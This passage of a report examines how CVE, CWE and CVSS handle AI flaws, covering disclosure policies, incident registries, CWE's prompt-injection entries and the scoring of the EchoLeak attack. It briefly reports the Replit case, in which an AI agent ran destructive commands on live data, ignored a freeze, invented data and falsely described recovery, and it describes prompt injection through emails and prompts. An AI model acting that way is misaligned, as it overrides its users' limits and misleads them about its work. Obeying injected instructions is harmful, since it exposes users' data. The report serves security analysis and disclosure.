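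The Program has been slow to offer more specific guidance. By August 2024 it had published the first post in a planned blog series on AI, according to its minutes (CVE Program, 2024). That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might define the scope for AI if CVE did not, according to separate minutes (CVE Program, 2024). By October 2025 the working group had a draft playbook on when to assign identifiers, covering problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

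A newer project with a similar name, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, has a different purpose. It would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their AI finds. The board confirmed in August that the pilot works within the existing rules, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The pilot therefore does not address flaws in how models behave.

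### The case against naming flaws in models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs should almost never be assigned to models. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, the visitor can insert commands and extract data. The database is working as designed, and the vulnerability is in the website. By the same reasoning, a model that responds to a malicious prompt is doing what it always does, and the application should have controlled access or caught the prompt.

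For any proposed identifier, NVIDIA asks whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people fix it. For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. Any model that people can query freely is open to some form of extraction or manipulation, so an identifier would only repeat common knowledge. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, for example so that it misreads any image with a hidden mark, because users can find and replace the poisoned file. CVE's rules similarly allow, but do not require, an identifier for a product that someone has modified to be malicious.

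The second question is a good one and probably rules out most general complaints about language models. The database comparison is weaker. A website's programmer can reliably separate commands from data, but nobody can yet do that for a language model, so fixing the application may not be possible. NVIDIA also cites only the first part of CVE's definition, omitting the part about security policies that the CVE working group relied on when it said a model might qualify.

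### What AI companies exclude

A researcher who finds a flaw usually goes first to the company responsible, so it matters which kinds of flaws companies are willing to review. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 companies (36 percent) had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no public reporting channel.

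The table shows how often the policies that mentioned AI flaws declared some of the main types in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
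| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept flaws that look like ordinary security problems, as well as model extraction, which threatens their own property. They mostly reject flaws in the model's output. The counts are small and come from policies dated 2025 or earlier. At least twenty companies changed their AI rules in 2024 and more than fifteen did by August 2025, so the exact counts will have changed since.

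Eight companies excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they regarded as expected. Five rejected flaws that a researcher could not reproduce reliably. Google argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". That is a reasonable ground for excluding a flaw from a bug bounty, which pays researchers for findings that engineers can repair, but a poor reason to leave the flaw without a name. Under CVE's rules, CNAs assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

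An exclusion doesn't always mean that a company ignores the problem, since Google and a few others send AI flaws to a separate channel. But Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving companies in their sample. Most concerned content safety, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The flaws that most often become public incidents are therefore the ones companies are least likely to accept as vulnerabilities.

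### Why AI flaws are harder to count

CVE counts flaws as separate vulnerabilities if they can be fixed independently. This works for conventional software because programmers can usually say what the fix is and whether it worked, but they often can't for AI models.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that a report about a machine learning model has to meet a standard of statistical validity, unlike an ordinary vulnerability report. Suppose a prompt works once in 50 tries on average. A company that tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it work, and may conclude in good faith that the report is wrong. A useful report has to give the number of attempts and successes, which a single screenshot does not show.

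The same problem returns after the fix. If retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, the flaw is still there, and an attacker who can automate the prompt needs about 50 tries on average. An engineer would need to see about 150 attempts fail in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2 percent. Under CVE's rules, a CNA may give what remains after an incomplete fix a new identifier or keep the old one. Incomplete fixes are occasional mistakes in ordinary software, but nearly every fix to a model may be incomplete, so the total number of identifiers would depend heavily on which option each CNA prefers.

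Version numbers are another weak point. A company that hosts a model can change it without telling anyone, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. Software that people install themselves can also have version problems. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains that security scanners decide whether a program is vulnerable by checking whether its version falls within an affected range, which only works if the versions can be put in order. The popular program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other AI projects ship development snapshots or a "latest" version whose contents keep changing. A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers either fails or misjudges these, so it misses vulnerable copies and flags safe ones.

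One prompt may work on many companies' models, as Longpre and colleagues note. If CVE accepted jailbreaks, ten similar prompts that all work on models from five companies would get at least five identifiers, because products that don't share vulnerable code get separate ones. There could be fifty if each company could block each prompt separately with a filter. If a CNA couldn't tell whether the prompts had independent fixes, the rules would favour one identifier per company, again five in total. One could even argue for a single identifier, as with an image format that nobody can handle safely. Each of these totals follows from a reasonable reading of the rules, so the count would mean very little.

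### Extending CVE or starting another list

The main argument for extending CVE is that it already exists, with hundreds of CNAs, tools that read its records, and rules that cover AI products and favour assigning an identifier in unclear cases. If people agree on a new kind of "vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules. A second list would also force people to decide whether a flaw is a safety or a security problem before they could name it, which they often don't know on the first day.

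The main argument for a separate scheme is that CVE defines vulnerabilities in terms of security. Cattell and colleagues point out that bias and untrustworthy behaviour go beyond the usual meaning of a vulnerability. They propose coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend coordinated disclosure to the wider range of problems in AI systems. CVE could in theory widen its definition to match, but it already adds hundreds of records a day that nobody has time to enrich, and reports of bad model answers could easily outnumber those records.

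The oldest attempts at a separate list show how hard it is to get people to use one. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, gives each entry an identifier and a short description, much as CVE does. AVID separates vulnerabilities from reports, so several pieces of evidence can support one named flaw. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that AVID's public entries comprise 13 vulnerabilities for 2022 and 27 for 2023. By comparison, CVE launched with 321 entries. AVID relies on contributors, and AI companies don't have to submit anything or use AVID's names in their own notices.

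*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by having the builders of AI systems issue separate identifiers for safety hazards. The paper would prefer a central body and admits that without one, identifiers could overlap and cause confusion, but it considers the arrangement better than nothing. That may be true for a company's own customers, but a name that only its issuer uses doesn't solve the problem that CVE solved in 1999. The arrangement also makes the company the only judge of its own product, with nobody to appeal to.

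Incidents need their own names because CVE names vulnerabilities, not events. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and attaches every news report about the event to that number. It held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024. It has been far more successful than AVID, probably partly because its editors can work from press coverage without the company's cooperation.

The most workable arrangement is probably to keep CVE for security flaws, including the occasional one in a model, and to use a second list for other flaws and a third for incidents, with links between the three. CVE records already link to outside databases. The second list is the hard part because no organisation has yet had both the authority and the money to run it.

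### The DEF CON trial

A trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 tested what it would take to judge reports for such a list. In the trial, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

The organisers had a panel from OLMo's own safety programme compare each submission with the model's documentation, rather than judge whether an answer was bad in itself. The panel paid a bounty if the participant had shown that the documentation needed to change to make the model's purpose, abilities or hazards clear. This cleverly avoids the difficulty that the CVE working group met a few months later, because if a company has written down what its model should and shouldn't do, a flaw is a measurable gap between the document and the behaviour.

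The approach has two weaknesses. The company that made the model also judged the reports, much as a software maker does under CVE's right of first refusal. A company can also close a gap by rewriting the document, which warns users but leaves the model unchanged. McGregor and colleagues drew largely practical lessons about how to run the reporting process, what the reports should contain and how to staff a safety team. Judging a claim about a model's general behaviour takes more expertise than checking whether a program crashes, and a scheme that accepted such claims from everyone would have to pay for that expertise.

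### The Agent Incident Registry

The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues is the most careful attempt so far to set counting rules for AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vendor notices, academic papers, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source or quotation, a similar title, or the same vendor and date. A curator reviewed each possible match and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

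Each record has an identifier made of a year and a number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion. The registry never reassigns an identifier. Each record also needs at least one source and a word-for-word quotation that supports its claim. The quotation shows that somebody made the claim but does not prove that every detail is right.

A record can stand for one event, one campaign, one coordinated advisory or one distinct vulnerability. Several reports of the same event become one record, and an attack campaign gets one record even if it used many malicious files. A vulnerability and its later use in an attack get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm. If someone had used EchoLeak to steal from a company a year later, the theft could have received a second record.

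These rules suit agents better because they avoid the question of whether flaws can be fixed independently. However, the registry excludes tests for bias, and it doesn't accept ordinary text-only jailbreaks unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Most jailbreaks therefore fall outside the registry, as well as CVE's definition and most bounty policies.

The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence, which is why EchoLeak doesn't qualify.

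| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The few exceptions in the last two classes are real cases of harm. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

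Nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble, so the 38 percent figure isn't the rate at which agents cause harm. It also depends on how much researchers publish. If they had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities with the same results, the share would have fallen to 27 percent without any change in how agents behaved.

A single source can also change the figures. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24 percent involved realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding it raises the share to 31 percent. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

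The comparison between more and less autonomous agents is misleading for the same reason. In those 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8 percent of cases with simple assistants and 54 percent of cases with fully autonomous agents. But researchers' disclosures dominate the records on assistants, and real attacks and failures make up much more of the records on autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of cases, the shares with realised harm were 42 and 45 percent, respectively. Some of the groups are too small for a precise comparison, so the adjusted figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless.

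One curator made or settled the registry's first labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of how consistently two people would apply the rules. The authors' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. They planned a way for people to request corrections independently of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026. One curator can keep 487 records fairly consistent, but a registry that handled as many reports as CVE would need many more people to make the same decisions and a way to settle their disagreements.

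## CWE: classifying causes, and the AI taxonomies beside it

Names alone don't show which flaws share a cause, so software security uses CWE to classify causes. MITRE has run the list in public for 20 years, and version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), only four of which are specific to AI.

### Levels, parents and views

CWE assigns each weakness one of four levels, which from most general to most specific are pillar, class, base and variant. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* distinguishes the lower three by how many of five aspects of a mistake an entry typically specifies: behaviour, property, resource, technology and programming language. A class specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

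Specific CWE entries link to more general parent entries. Some vulnerabilities depend on more than one weakness. In a chain, one weakness leads to the next, while in a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at once.

CWE offers several views of its list of weaknesses for different users. One shows the complete hierarchy. Another, View-1003, has only 130 common weaknesses, and NVD analysts choose from it when they add a class to a CVE record. In April 2026 MITRE added a view for AI products. A view isn't a weakness, so nobody may enter one as the cause of a vulnerability.

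### Classifying one vulnerability

Suppose a home router has a web page for testing its connection. The user types an internet address, and the router's software pastes the text into an operating system command and runs it. An attacker types an address, a semicolon and a second command, and the router runs both commands.

The first step is to separate the mistake from its result, because CWE classifies mistakes. "An attacker can take over the router" is the result. The mistake is that the software put outside text into a command without making it harmless.

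The next step is to work down the hierarchy:

- CWE-707 (pillar) covers every failure to neutralise data, meaning to make it harmless.
- CWE-74 (class) covers data that some other component will then interpret.
- CWE-77 (class) covers cases in which that data becomes part of a command.
- CWE-78 (base) covers operating system commands.

MITRE labels every entry Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited for this purpose, and recommends a base or variant wherever an accurate one exists. The router's vulnerability therefore belongs under CWE-78. If the software had passed the text to a function that runs text as program code, the vulnerability would instead belong under the variant CWE-95, a child of CWE-94 (code injection).

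From CWE-78, a programmer knows to look for every place where the software builds an operating system command. CWE-74 would also be correct for the router, but it covers attacks on databases and web pages too, which need different repairs. Microsoft also assigned CWE-74 to EchoLeak. Someone who sees only "CWE-74" on both records can't tell a router that needs a few lines of new code from an AI assistant whose basic problem nobody knows how to fix completely.

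### How good the classifications are

CNAs are attaching classes more often. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) covers 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. CNAs had supplied a class for 67 percent of them, up from 53 percent in the previous year's data. The other third depended on CISA or the NVD to add one later, and the NVD has since stopped doing so for most records.

It is harder to say how many of the classes are right. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that software flagged 9,468 records, or 24 percent, for review because the class was too general or often misused, or because keywords in the description suggested a different one. MITRE calls the keyword list imperfect, so this share is not an error rate. MITRE then asked the 281 CNAs responsible, which knew most about the vulnerabilities, to check their records, and gave them suggestions from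 a language model. They answered for 2,459 records, about a quarter of those flagged, and some answers only confirmed the original class.

MITRE sees a marked improvement in the use of Discouraged entries, whose share of the classifications that count towards its Top 25 list fell from 10.2 to 5.4 percent in a year. The improvement is smaller than that drop suggests, because the share of fully Allowed entries also fell, from 82.3 to 79.2 percent, as the share of Allowed-with-Review entries doubled to 15.4 percent.

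None of these figures measures how often two people would choose different classes for the same vulnerability. MITRE suspects that some high-volume CNAs have their own classification habits, but its analysis did not compare CNAs. Comparing them would be worthwhile because a single large CNA can change the national statistics, as the 2025 Top 25 showed.

### What this does to the Top 25

The CWE Top 25 is MITRE's annual list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The score for each weakness is

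score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of records with that class, and severity is their average CVSS score. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness has to be both common and fairly severe to rank high. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other visitors' browsers, came first in 2025, followed by SQL injection, an attack on databases.

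Because the formula counts classifications, its results depend partly on people's classification habits. The CNA with the most flagged records often listed both the correct specific weakness and its more general parent, so one record added to two totals. MITRE removed the parents, which noticeably reduced the number of vague entries in the ranking.

MITRE's own method had a larger effect. Until 2025 it converted every class to the nearest ancestor among the 130 in View-1003, and dropped those without one. In 2025 it used the classes as supplied. CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 if all its children had counted towards it. If average severity had been similar, the old method would have given it nearly three times the score. CWE-269 fell off the list, but this is not evidence that programmers had become better at managing privileges.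 Four of the six new entries had been missing from earlier lists because of the old method.

The list is still a reasonable guide to which mistakes are common. Cross-site scripting gained more than 3,000 records in a year, and no plausible correction would move it from the top. Small year-to-year changes mean much less.

### Widely attached, less often used

MITRE wants organisations to use CWE to prevent whole classes of mistakes, but there is less evidence that they do this than that they fill in the CWE field. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a CISA review of the previous two years found 41.5 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities belonged to classes that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, because they are well understood and easy to detect. Command injection, the router's flaw, is one of these classes.

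This figure doesn't count the mistakes programmers avoided, and attackers presumably prefer easy targets. But it shows that naming and numbering a mistake isn't enough to stop people from making it. A CNA can add a class to a record in a minute, after the vulnerable product is on sale. To prevent such mistakes, the company has to look for patterns in its own records and then change how its programmers work, which takes much more work and produces nothing outsiders can see.

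### What changed in CWE 5.0

Version 5.0 mostly changes how CWE stores information. MITRE renamed categories, which collect related weaknesses, to "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes. Each entry can now list its "dimensions", the aspects of a mistake that it specifies, and a link between two entries can state which dimensions they differ on. A new "overlaps" link covers the uncommon case of weaknesses that partly coincide. These additions should help people choose between similar entries, which is where many classifications go wrong.

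Some of the changes break software that reads the old format, so MITRE released version 4.21 the same day, with the same content fitted into the old structure where possible. Companies don't have to switch at once, but those that don't will get some of the new information only as notes in ordinary text.

Custom phases matter most for AI. Each entry lists the phases of a product's development in which a mistake can arise, and the old phases came from ordinary software. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, lists model training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as a possible cause, but puts it under "Implementation", the phase for writing code. Version 5.0 allows separate AI phases, but according to MITRE's list of changes, it revised only the examples in CWE-1427 and added no weaknesses to the AI-specific grouping.

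### The entries for AI

The AI view contains 17 weaknesses, of which 13 are ordinary ones that often appear in AI products, such as command injection and missing authorisation. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities turn out to be about mistakes of this kind, so it makes sense to include them. The four AI-specific entries are:

- CWE-1039, failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system
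- CWE-1426, failing to check a generative model's output against the product's security, content or privacy policy
- CWE-1427, building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell it from the developer's instructions
- CWE-1434, running a generative model with settings that produce too many errors

MITRE illustrates CWE-1427 with an app that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two CWE numbers, which the app puts into a prompt. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second number, and the model writes one. The app's developer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by a number.

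The fix works because the app expects only numbers. An assistant that reads email can't reject everything else. The entry's advice to sanitise user input is therefore sound for the pirate poem but much too optimistic for EchoLeak. The entry rates this mitigation as highly effective even though, according to its own description, a model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction.

CWE-1426 covers improper validation of generative AI output. In an example from GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a chat program displayed ChatGPT's answers without making them safe for a web page, which led to cross-site scripting. The definition could cover almost any bad output. MITRE discourages using the entry because people often misinterpret it and it may change substantially.

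Few records use either entry. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the newest from August 2026, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three under CWE-1426. These numbers understate how common the problems are, because CNAs file similar flaws under different entries. GCVE lists the GitLab prompt injection flaw under CWE-1427 but a similar one in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, under CWE-1426, because Mattermost had failed to restrict which internet domains the model could request. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by searching for CWE-1427 will miss the one in Mattermost, as well as EchoLeak.

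### EchoLeak and Replit in CWE

CWE-1427 had been available for seven months when Microsoft published the EchoLeak record. CWE-1427 describes the problem far better than CWE-74, two steps above it in the hierarchy.

CWE-1427 still isn't a perfect fit for EchoLeak. According to its usage notes, the root cause may be a different weakness if a product builds prompts from third-party sources that it shouldn't have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak fits that description because the instructions came from an outsider's email, but the notes don't list a better entry. A chain would probably be the most informative choice, with CWE-1427 for treating the email as instructions and CWE-1426 for letting the response expose the data. MITRE already describes other prompt injection cases as chains, but this one is awkward because MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426.

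The Replit deletion has at least two causes that CWE can describe. The agent could run destructive commands on live data although its task didn't require that, which fits CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for this entry, so someone searching for an agent problem may find it. Development and live use shared a single database, which fits CWE-653, improper isolation. Both entries point to sensible repairs, and Replit has promised to separate the databases, which would address the second cause.

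CWE has no good entry for the ignored freeze, the invented data or the false claim about recovery. One could file all three under CWE-1426, on the grounds that Replit didn't check the agent's output against a policy. But that would put a destructive command, a fictional customer and a false statement in one class, even though each needs a different check to catch it. It also wouldn't explain why the model produced them. That gap may be unavoidable for now, since a class should describe a mistake that someone knows how to look for, and researchers can't yet trace most such behaviour to a particular mistake in training.

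### A separate list for AI

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that CWE can't fully capture weaknesses that come from a system's data and learning algorithm. It proposes an "AI-CWE" with four main classes: insufficient validation of malicious samples, poor filtering of noisy or altered data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and missing privacy safeguards.

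Fazelnia and colleagues are right about the gap. None of the four AI-specific entries in CWE covers poisoned training data, for example. But their own classes overlap, and are about as general as the CWE classes that MITRE tells people to avoid. Their sample record describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. It lists the weakness as "lack of appropriate privacy safeguard", which would fit hundreds of problems. A separate root-cause field records that the model reveals the probability of every possible answer. The suggested repair, to show only the most likely answers, follows from that field alone.

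Adding entries to CWE seems better than maintaining a second list, and MITRE has started a group to work across software, hardware and AI. The main obstacle is that, as MITRE notes, it is still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, because most research has concentrated on the attacks. For example, MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for CWE-1427 but explains that the term describes an attack.

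### Taxonomies of attacks, risks and harms

Most AI taxonomies classify something other than mistakes. MITRE ATLAS, for example, lists the techniques attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. According to OWASP (2025), the list's reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says the list draws on real incidents. The first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which malicious content changes an agent's goal, and the list also covers the misuse of tools. These entries are broader than techniques and suit a team that wants a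 checklist before deploying an agent.

Other taxonomies start from the harm. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that this taxonomy counts an event as an AI harm only if someone suffered harm, something harmful happened, an AI system was involved, and the harm was directly linked to the system's behaviour. AIAAIC, a manually compiled catalogue, also includes controversies and records the sector and the type of harm. The OECD's incident monitor records how severe the harm was, who was affected and where.

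The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels events from the AI Incident Database by cause and domain. Unlike CWE, it defines cause by whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system was deployed. These labels are useful for policy, but they don't identify a flaw that an engineer could fix. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is closer to CWE. It links a system's purpose and methods to the probable technical cause of its failure, such as too little training data. Annotators can record their confidence and quote the text they relied on, which suits incidents that outsiders know only from press reports.

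The table shows roughly how the two cases from 2025 would fit.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Mistakes in design or code | CWE-1427, with some doubt | CWE-250 and CWE-653 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | Prompt injection | None, since nobody attacked |
| OWASP agentic list | Risks of agents | Agent goal hijack | Tool misuse |
| CSET | Harms | No documented harm | Lost work |
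| MIT, by cause | Who, intent and timing | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intent unclear, after deployment |
| MIT, by domain | Area of risk | Privacy and security | AI system safety and failures |

These taxonomies have an adoption problem much like CWE's. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for both CSET and GMF, but most reports contain only basic facts such as the title, date and organisation involved. Even a well-defined harm taxonomy can't support reliable counts if editors apply it to only some incidents.

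### Why one hierarchy can't hold them all

These lists don't fit into a single hierarchy, although merging them would let a reporter choose only one code. A hierarchy works when every entry is a kind of whatever is above it. Operating system command injection, for example, is a kind of command injection, so everything true of command injection is also true of it. But data loss is one possible result of unnecessary privilege, not a kind of it, and dozens of other mistakes can also cause data loss. A merged hierarchy would have to repeat "data loss" under each of them, and anyone who wanted the total would have to find every copy.

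A hierarchy that ran from mistakes through attack techniques to harms would have no complete path for either EchoLeak or the Replit deletion. EchoLeak had a mistake and an attack technique but no documented harm, while the Replit deletion had mistakes and harm but no attack technique.

Some lists mix the levels anyway. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) draws on more than 1,200 incidents for a taxonomy of 29 groups, which range from problems with input and model behaviour to compliance failures and harms after deployment. A hiring model that illegally rejects older applicants could reasonably go under behaviour, compliance or harm. This overlap is tolerable in a checklist, where it only makes someone consider the same risk twice, but in a public database two careful people could file the same event differently without either being wrong.

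### Crosswalks

The usual alternative is a crosswalk, a table that links entries in one list to entries in another. The CISA review that Lagonsin describes linked six CWE classes to 26 ATT&CK techniques. The links help a software maker, because removing a few kinds of mistake would make many techniques harder to use. They help an investigator less, because each class has more than four techniques on average, so knowing the mistake doesn't show which one the attacker used.

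Crosswalks also have gaps, especially for AI. MITRE's D3FEND catalogues defensive techniques and links them to attacks and weaknesses. MITRE's experimental page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* doesn't link CWE-1427 to any attack technique or countermeasure, and MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* doesn't link CWE-1426 to any either. MITRE maintains ATLAS, CWE and D3FEND, so these gaps can't be due to the lists belonging to different organisations.

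Links between overlapping lists can also look more precise than they are. When Kumar and colleagues matched their agent records to OWASP's list, many records could have several codes and 36 fell outside the list, so they don't use the codes to estimate how common each risk is.

The old Top 25 method shows how much detail a conversion can remove even within one list. It would have moved 88 records to CWE-269 from CWE-250, the entry that MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency". Nobody could then have separated them from the other privilege problems without going back to the original records. If the Replit deletion had been a CVE record under CWE-250, the method would have moved it too, and the statistics would have lost the one class that fits agents with too much power. An AI reporting scheme can avoid most of this loss by giving the mistake, the technique and the harm separate fields, allowing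 any of them to be empty, and keeping the original code next to every converted one.

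## CVSS: how severity is calculated and how well the scores hold up

CVSS severity scores are meant to help companies decide how soon to fix a vulnerability, which they can't judge from its name and cause alone. A US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003, and FIRST took it over in 2005. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. Many organisations still use version 3.1, as Microsoft did when it scored EchoLeak in 2025.

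### From eight judgements to a score

To score a vulnerability with CVSS, an analyst makes eight judgements, called the "base metrics", and a formula turns them into a number. Almost every possible answer has a fixed value. The table gives the values for version 3.1 from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Possible answers |
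|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack works at will or needs preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
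| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed, with no value of its own |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How much of the service stops working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope is "changed" when the damage from a flaw crosses a boundary. For example, cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a flaw inside one virtual machine might let an attacker take over the physical computer. When the scope is changed, the values for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5.

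NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. It begins by combining the three kinds of damage:

combined damage = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The next step converts this into an impact score. If the scope is unchanged,

impact = 6.42 × combined damage

If the scope is changed,

impact = 7.52 × (combined damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined damage − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four metrics give a score for how easy the attack is:

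exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. The maximum is 10, and the result is rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the base score is zero. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

### EchoLeak: 9.3, 7.5 or something else

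A "vector" is shorthand for an analyst's answers. It uses the abbreviations in the table, so "AV:N" means that the attack vector is "network". In the record at GCVE, Microsoft answered "network" for attack vector, "low" for complexity, "none" for both privileges and user interaction, and "changed" for scope. It rated the damage as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. In other words, anyone on the internet could attack at will, without an account or the victim's help. The attack crossed a security boundary, exposed a great deal of information, allowed some alteration of data, and stopped nothing from working. The score follows in four steps:

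- combined damage = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657
- impact = 7.52 × 0.628 − 0.004 = 4.717
- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

The NVD's analysts gave the same answers on six of the eight metrics, but they rated scope as unchanged and saw no damage to integrity. Their impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

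Scope accounts for more of the gap. Changing only the scope in Microsoft's vector lowers the score to 8.2, while changing only integrity lowers it to 8.6. The record gives no reasons for either choice. Its one-sentence description mentions only information disclosure, which supports the NVD's choice on integrity. The right choice on scope depends on whether Copilot and the emails and documents it reads form one system or several, and either view is reasonable.

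Both sets of analysts agreed that the attack needed no user interaction, but that is debatable too, because the leak happened only after the victim asked Copilot something. If that counts as interaction, Microsoft's score drops from 9.3 to 8.2 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. Defensible scores for this one well-documented vulnerability therefore range from medium to critical.

EchoLeak isn't an unusual case. The NIST staff who run the NVD check a sample of each CNA's scores against their own. They agreed with Microsoft on 262 of 320 metric values, or 81.9 percent, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 09/13/2025* (2025). Each vulnerability has eight values, so that is about one and a half disagreements per vulnerability.

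### Do people give the same answers?

Microsoft might have known things about EchoLeak that NIST didn't, so a fairer test gives many people the same description. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, did this with 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each scored four vulnerabilities from a set of eight, using version 3.1. The analysis focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, because experienced users had named these as the metrics that cause arguments.

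People disagree about how to score some vulnerabilities in CVSS. In one study, participants scored an Adobe Acrobat vulnerability that required the victim to open a malicious PDF. About 60 percent called this a local attack, since the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. The rest called it a network attack, since the PDF usually arrives over the internet. CVSS's official examples favour "local", but they also include a recommendation to choose "network" if the victim could load the file either locally or over the network.

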